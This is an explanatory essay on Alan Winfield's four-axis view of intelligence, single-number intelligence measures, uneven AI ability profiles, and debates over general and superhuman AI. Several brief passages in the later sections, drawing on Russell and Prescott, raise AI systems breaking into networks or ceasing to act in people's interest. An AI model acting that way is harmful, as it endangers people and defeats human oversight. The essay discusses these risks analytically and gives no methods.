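B beats A outright because it scores at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. Neither B nor C beats the other outright. C has the higher unweighted total, but B has the higher total if individual intelligence counts double, and the vector doesn't determine which weights are right. People don't beat ants outright either, because Winfield guesses that ants rate higher on the morphological and swarm axes.

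If scores on the four kinds of intelligence were independent and never tied, an agent would have a 1 in 16 chance of beating another on all four axes. Either agent could win, so only one pair in eight would have an outright winner. With ten axes, it would be one pair in 512. Outright wins would be much more common if the scores tended to rise and fall together.

Totals also depend on the scale. Winfield wondered whether his axes should be logarithmic. That change would preserve outright wins but could reverse the order of two totals. On two axes, for example, scores of 1 and 9 add up to 10, and scores of 4 and 4 add up to 8. After taking logarithms to base 2, the first pair adds up to about 3.2 and the second to 4. A logarithmic axis also cannot include zero, the score Winfield gave many of his robots on at least one axis.

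No axis measures how well the four kinds work together, although Winfield says that intelligence emerges from their integration. His e-puck robots, which imitated each other, used what they had learned alone to decide which copied movements to keep. A robot that could learn both alone and by imitation, but never used one to check the other, could get the same scores for individual and social intelligence.

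*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) comes closest to a remedy, though it addresses AI systems in general. It combines a system's scores using a range of averages, from the ordinary one to others that penalise weak abilities more heavily. One of these, the geometric mean, multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a single zero makes the result zero. On Winfield's axes, it would give zero to the crocodile, the ant and every robot whose four ratings he settled. Such averages penalise gaps, but a system can score well on every ability without those abilities working together.

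### The case for one number

Legg and Hutter, whose one-sentence definition Winfield set aside, avoid choosing weights for separate abilities by averaging over every environment instead. Their formula, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. The agent π is a rule for choosing an action, given everything it has observed and done so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

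The result is a single scale for any agent that can receive rewards. Unlike the action count and empowerment, it measures how well an agent chooses. But K cannot be computed exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula isn't straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify the weights.

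The formula also has no obvious way to account for an agent's body. It represents the agent as a rule that turns observations into actions, but the coffee gripper's skill lies in what happens after the action, when the balloon touches the egg. A swarm is easier to include if we treat the whole colony as a single agent.

A more practical argument for one number comes from AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one capability number to each of 179 models, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

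score = σ(α (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's capability came out at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so the formula predicts about 83% and 93% for them on that test.

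With one number per model, the fit explained 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture a model's abilities, and that they used one for simplicity.

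Other researchers have looked for a general factor, which psychologists call g in people. If those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single underlying factor can account for much of the variation in their scores. In people it typically accounts for 40–60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found about 66% in 2024, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

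Part of this is due to the models' ages. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so their scores rise together, just as height and vocabulary do in a group of children of different ages. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the main factor explained 90% of the variation. It still explained 77% after he removed the trend over time. He also found signs that the pattern is weakening. On four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But this last group contained only four models, too few to prove anything.

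Test scores can share a common factor without having a common cause. Krakauer notes that scores could rise together because language models learn from overlapping text and because their makers aim at the same well-known benchmarks. He prefers to speak of the dimension of intelligence, with different animals and machines occupying different parts of a larger space. This is close to Winfield's view.

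### Uneven profiles

When researchers compare models with people instead of with one another, the profile looks much less even. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on a theory of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of intelligence tests. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the total score.

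The models evaluated in studies from 2024 and 2025 did well on knowledge and badly on storing long-term memories, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% for speed and zero for long-term memory still gets nine points for its speed, although it may be unable to retain anything new between sessions. Winfield's vector has the same weighting problem, with four axes instead of ten. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a profile that would show how a system compares with a sample of people on each of ten mental faculties.

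Later models are still uneven, though the gaps are harder to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants. When a model had to get every variant right on each of four tries, the five averaged 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

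The researchers built these questions from ones that at least one model had already failed, which exaggerates the weakness. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses across 2,876 questions about images, and its design establishes, independently of how models perform, that people can solve its tasks.

These results don't contradict the general factor. If three models score 60, 75 and 90 on knowledge and 20, 30 and 40 on vision, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one number can rank the models without error. Yet all three are far worse at vision than at knowledge. The correlation doesn't show that each model is equally good at everything, or that a person with the same average would have the same strengths.

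Neither finding is a test of Winfield's four axes. The benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, computer use, games, and some images and video. None involves a physical robot or a swarm, and a factor can only summarise abilities that the benchmarks measure. The models are also far more similar to one another than an ant is to a car.

A real test would need scores on all four axes for many different animals and robots, and nobody has collected them. Ant species that teach tend to have small colonies, which is one hint that scores on the four axes may not rise together.

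## What the framework says about general and superhuman AI

The 2017 paper is about physical robots and contains no forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Winfield connects the framework to AGI in other articles, talks and interviews, where the idea that intelligence is not one thing is only one of several reasons he gives for doubt about AGI. Most of the other reasons don't depend on it.

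### What Winfield said between 2014 and 2018

In early 2014, an interview with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, then Google's newest director of engineering, led to headlines about robots outsmarting their makers by 2029. Winfield replied that March on Robohub with *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014). He began by pointing out that people have several kinds of intelligence, and named logical, emotional and social intelligence, the last of which he described as sensing what others believe and feel. He had already been lecturing on his four kinds for about two years, so the argument apparently depends only on there being several kinds, whichever they are.

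The rest of the article explains why such a robot would be hard to build. Winfield argued that human intelligence is embodied, so engineers would have to design a robot's body and mind together, which nobody knew how to do. People also need years of growth and teaching to become adults, and a robot with the same potential might not have time to grow up by 2029. Computing power would be necessary but not enough, just as marble is not enough to build a cathedral without a design. Finally, people can apply what they learn to completely different problems, an ability that Winfield identified with AGI and considered an unsolved problem. He did concede that a robot as smart as a person would not have to be conscious.

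At a British Academy debate three years later, he went further than "not soon" and called the threat of an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy" that might suit a pub conversation. His opening statement, printed in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), argued that robots need the same dull safety engineering as washing machines and aeroplanes, backed by standards, regulation and an accident investigation branch for driverless cars. He wanted people to worry about the "rather unintelligent" AIs that were already deciding their loan applications. He did not argue from kinds of intelligence.

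In his York keynote of June 2018, Winfield went straight from the four axes to AGI. He said AI still lacked the ability to carry knowledge from one context to a completely different one. His example of success was Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He judged the gap between existing AI and Data to be about the same as the gap between existing spacecraft engines and warp drive.

The comparison is an opinion with no calculation behind it, and it is unfair in one respect, because human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, while nobody knows whether a warp drive is. It also doesn't follow from the four axes, since none of them measures generalisation. The driverless car has considerable individual intelligence on Winfield's chart but can only drive, and a robot with a little of all four kinds could be just as narrow. Winfield also noted in the keynote that computers had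 played expert chess for over 20 years, while no robot could go into your kitchen and make a cup of tea, and that remark has lasted better.

### The energy cost of evolving a mind

The keynote also ruled out one route to thinking machines, artificial evolution, because it would take too much energy. Winfield had worked on this estimate in 2014, partly in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that once people evolve an AI they can soon extend the process to produce a better one. Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, gives the cost as

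E = gpe

where g is the number of generations, p is the size of the population, and e is the energy needed to simulate one creature and test its fitness.

To get a sense of scale, he first estimated how much energy it took for people to evolve. His upper bound is all the energy that photosynthesis has ever captured. He assumed 3,000 exajoules (EJ) a year for the 390 million years since plants spread over the land, and 1,500 EJ a year for the three billion years before that. The total is about 5.7 × 10¹² EJ. An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and people used about 539 EJ in 2010. For his lower bound, he counted only our direct ancestors, in seven stages from single cells to hominids, and left out the plants and insects they depended on. For each stage he multiplied the energy an individual needs to reach reproductive age by the number of generations and by a population size that he largely guessed.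 The result was about 8,000 EJ.

The multiplication contains a slip. The last column below shows what his own inputs give.

| Stage | Energy per individual (kJ) | Generations | Population | Winfield's result (EJ) | Recomputed (EJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hominid | 46,537,500 | 400,000 | 1,000 | 186 | 18.6 |
| Primate | 7,300,000 | 4 million | 1,000 | 292 | 29.2 |
| Mammal | 73,000 | 750 million | 10,000 | 5,475 | 547.5 |
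| Land vertebrate | 36,500 | 200 million | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Sea vertebrate | 36,500 | 200 million | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Multi-celled organism | 3,650 | 100 million | 100,000 | 365 | 36.5 |
| Single-celled organism | 0.0001 | 1.095 trillion | 100 million | 109 | 11 |
| Total | | | | 7,887 | 789 |

Every result is ten times too high, perhaps because of a mistake in converting units. The lower bound should therefore be about 790 EJ, or 1.5 years of world energy use at the 2010 rate, instead of 15. This hardly affects the argument, since the two bounds differ by a factor of 700 million.

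The estimate of the energy needed for artificial evolution matters more. In a blog post about the paper, *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, Winfield (2014) estimates that simulating and testing one creature with a brain as complex as ours would take 0.1 exajoules (EJ). He multiplies this by a million to allow for populations, generations, other species that would have to evolve alongside, and failed attempts. The total is 100,000 EJ, about 200 years of world energy use.

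The 0.1 EJ looks too high on the paper's own figures. Winfield starts from a simple robot controller, roughly comparable to a roundworm's nervous system. A desktop computer can evolve one in ten hours, using 9,000 kJ for 1,000 generations of 100 individuals, or 0.09 kJ per individual. He suggests that a creature with as many synapses as a person would take 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times more energy, or between a millionth and a ten-thousandth of an exajoule. He seems to have scaled up the energy for the whole run instead, and so counted the generations and the population twice. With the lower figures, his factor of a million gives 1 to 90 EJ, or at most two months of world energy use. But he called that factor very optimistic, and he had reason to. Even the roundworm-sized controller took 100,000 tests, and he expected complex creatures to need longer ones. With a factor of a billion, the total could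 again approach 100,000 EJ. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the energy needed could be manageable or prohibitive.

The estimate does not apply to AI trained on human data. The blog post lists three routes to human-equivalent AI (designing it, reverse-engineering it or evolving it), and the estimate covers only the last. A language model doesn't have to repeat the evolution of language, mathematics or common sense, because its developers adjust one network to fit text by people who already had all three. Training also uses a lot of energy, but E = gpe does not describe that energy use.

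### From "many kinds" to "not soon"

Like Winfield, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, drew conclusions about superhuman AI from the variety of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on his website The Technium, he argued that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions. He wrote that neither evolution nor intelligence is a ladder with people at the top. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expected AI to produce many new kinds of mind that would be different from ours but not superior.

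This is a sound objection to forecasts that assume AI climbs a single series of levels and that someone can count how many remain. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that AI gains one level at a time in a hierarchy, that it was not many levels short of the human neocortex, and that 2029 still looked comfortable as a date for human-level AI. If progress at chess is little guide to progress at making tea, nobody can predict when human-level robots will arrive by extending one trend line. Winfield's chart helps here because it at least shows some of the things a chess computer lacks.

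But his chart has no time axis. To conclude from the many kinds of intelligence that general or superhuman AI won't come soon, one also has to assume that engineers must build each kind separately and that each will take a long time. Winfield gave some evidence for the first assumption, since laboratories did tend to work on one kind at a time, but much less for the second.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Kelly in his book *Human Compatible*. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 article based on a chapter of the book, Russell accepts that intelligence has many sides and that comparing a Go program with a search engine is meaningless. He replies that a machine could still exceed people on every dimension that matters. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* makes the same point with baseball.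 Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, yet every major-league center fielder is better than the post's author at all of them. A reader objected that we know which skills make a center fielder but have no such list for intelligence. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Winfield's four axes.

Kelly also argued that no design can be the best at everything, because engineering always involves trade-offs. However, trade-offs apply when space, material and energy are fixed, and a data centre has far more of all three than a brain. A data centre could therefore be worse than a specialised machine at every task and still be better than a person.

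Russell's second reply doesn't depend on a machine beating people on every dimension. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, that means people aren't smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because we let them. On Winfield's own chart, people don't beat ants on every axis either, yet a person can easily destroy an ants' nest.

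A given risk therefore depends on the abilities that the harm requires. For example, a system doesn't need legs to break into computer networks. In the British Academy statement, Winfield relied on safety engineering to deal with whatever risks there are. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument, trusting society's "culture of safety". Russell replied that such a culture consists of people looking for ways things could fail. An engineer who has already dismissed a possible failure as a fantasy will not look for it.

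### Where a language model would sit

Winfield doesn't rate a language model in the paper, but his definitions partly show how one would score. A language model has no body, so it scores zero for morphological intelligence. A single model is not a swarm, and many copies working together would count as one only if they coordinated through local interactions, without a program directing them. A language model responds to stimuli, which is enough for individual intelligence, and developers can also train it by trial and error.

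On the social axis, Winfield's discussion of the top floor of Dennett's tower includes knowledge that others pass on in speech or writing. A model trained on a large share of what people have written resembles a learner who acquires knowledge this way. It also avoids the correspondence problem, because it both reads and produces text.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) would leave the model off the chart. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that large models are not agents and belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants. In their view, large models don't perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and set new goals the way people do. In Dennett's terms, the model would be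 a mind tool and its user the intelligent creature.

This is a good description of a model that summarises and rearranges text, but a poorer one of a model that finds a proof nobody had written down, since there is no earlier proof for it to pass on. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle have an agent's abilities, but in March 2025 they considered every such system very far from human capacities.

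Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) took the opposite view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* that February. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they define general intelligence as breadth across domains combined with real competence within them, and they don't demand perfection, because no person could meet that standard. The lowest of their three levels of evidence is ordinary conversation, the next includes olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two.

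They answer the objection that these models have no body with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His case shows that a mind can work at a high level with very little movement, but not that it can develop that way, because Hawking grew up with a body that moved. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further and argues that an intelligent agent needs motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes and learning from experience. On this account, the agent must also connect its symbols to its surroundings, which a digital agent can do without a body.

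Critics of the *Nature* comment object to its starting point. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces it to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does. Winfield could not easily join this criticism, because in 2011 he held that a fair test of robots and animals should measure how they act. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, are closer to his later view. They say that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so a comparison with one person leaves out most of it. The psychologist Tony Prescott (2013) had already based a forecast on a similar idea in *The AI singularity and runaway human intelligence*. He argued that AI should be compared with all human minds together, including whatever AI people use, and that by this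 measure it was unlikely to pull ahead. This is a better measure than the average adult for predicting who would win a contest, but it assumes that the AI people use will keep acting in their interest.

If the language model stays on the chart, it scores only on the individual and social axes, as the imitating e-pucks do. The e-pucks are toy-sized robots, while the language model can do research mathematics, so the number of axes on which a machine scores is a very poor measure of what it can do.

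### The 2014 reasons in late 2026

Winfield's forecast was about robots, and it may well prove right. With 2029 a little over two years away, no robot can reliably do the laundry, let alone everything else an adult does. His reasons have held up less well as claims about AI in general.

AI has now proved major open conjectures. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. AI also does a growing share of paid remote work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

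These results most weaken the claim that machines cannot generalise. The same models write proofs, software and business documents, which is a good deal of what Winfield meant in 2018 by carrying knowledge into a different context. The warp-drive comparison is therefore much less convincing now for AI without a body. It may still hold for an android like Data, who can also do physical tasks such as making tea.

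The argument from growing up applies only to machines that must develop as children do. Developers can train a model once and then copy it, so the copies don't have to repeat the training. Winfield was right that computing power alone would not be enough. But engineers found much of what was missing in the written record of human culture, without first needing the new theories of emergence and development that he thought necessary. Machines also turned out not to need bodies to do mathematics, though embodiment still matters for physical tasks such as housework.

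Of Winfield's points, the one about several kinds of intelligence has held up best. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* asks how systems that beat people at advanced mathematics can still fail at some primary-school problems. AI is uneven in the way Winfield described, but it still surpasses most people at particular kinds of work.

### The pause letter and later statements

In 2023 Winfield, along with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking developers to pause training powerful AI systems. He explained his reasons in a UWE Bristol interview, *Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements*. He was very worried about fake text, audio and video, and about the carbon emissions from large models. He mentioned a report of criminals who used a faked voice to convince a family that they had kidnapped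 its daughter. He was not worried that the systems were becoming more intelligent than people, because they had "no understanding whatsoever" of what they produced.

In Winfield's examples, a machine can cause harm without being more intelligent than people overall, such as by convincingly imitating one voice. But the same reasoning weakens his reassurance, because a system may not need understanding in his sense to become dangerous in other ways. It can produce a correct proof or successfully attack a network whether or not it understands anything.

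Winfield's view of superintelligence has changed very little, though he has changed his mind about machines before. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, recalls that until 2014 he thought it impossible to build a robot that chose its actions by ethical rules, and that he then built one. In notes posted in June 2025 from a talk at the Swindon Science Cafe, he asked whether AI itself poses an existential threat and answered no, adding that he feared human stupidity much more. In the same notes he mocked people who expect a superintelligent AI to save or destroy humanity, but he didn't explain why such an AI would be harmless or mention the four kinds of intelligence. Most of the talk was about energy, water, crime and the badly paid people who label data and screen violent content. In March 2026 he was a guest on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148*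 (2026), announced as an episode on standards for ethics and transparency in robotics.
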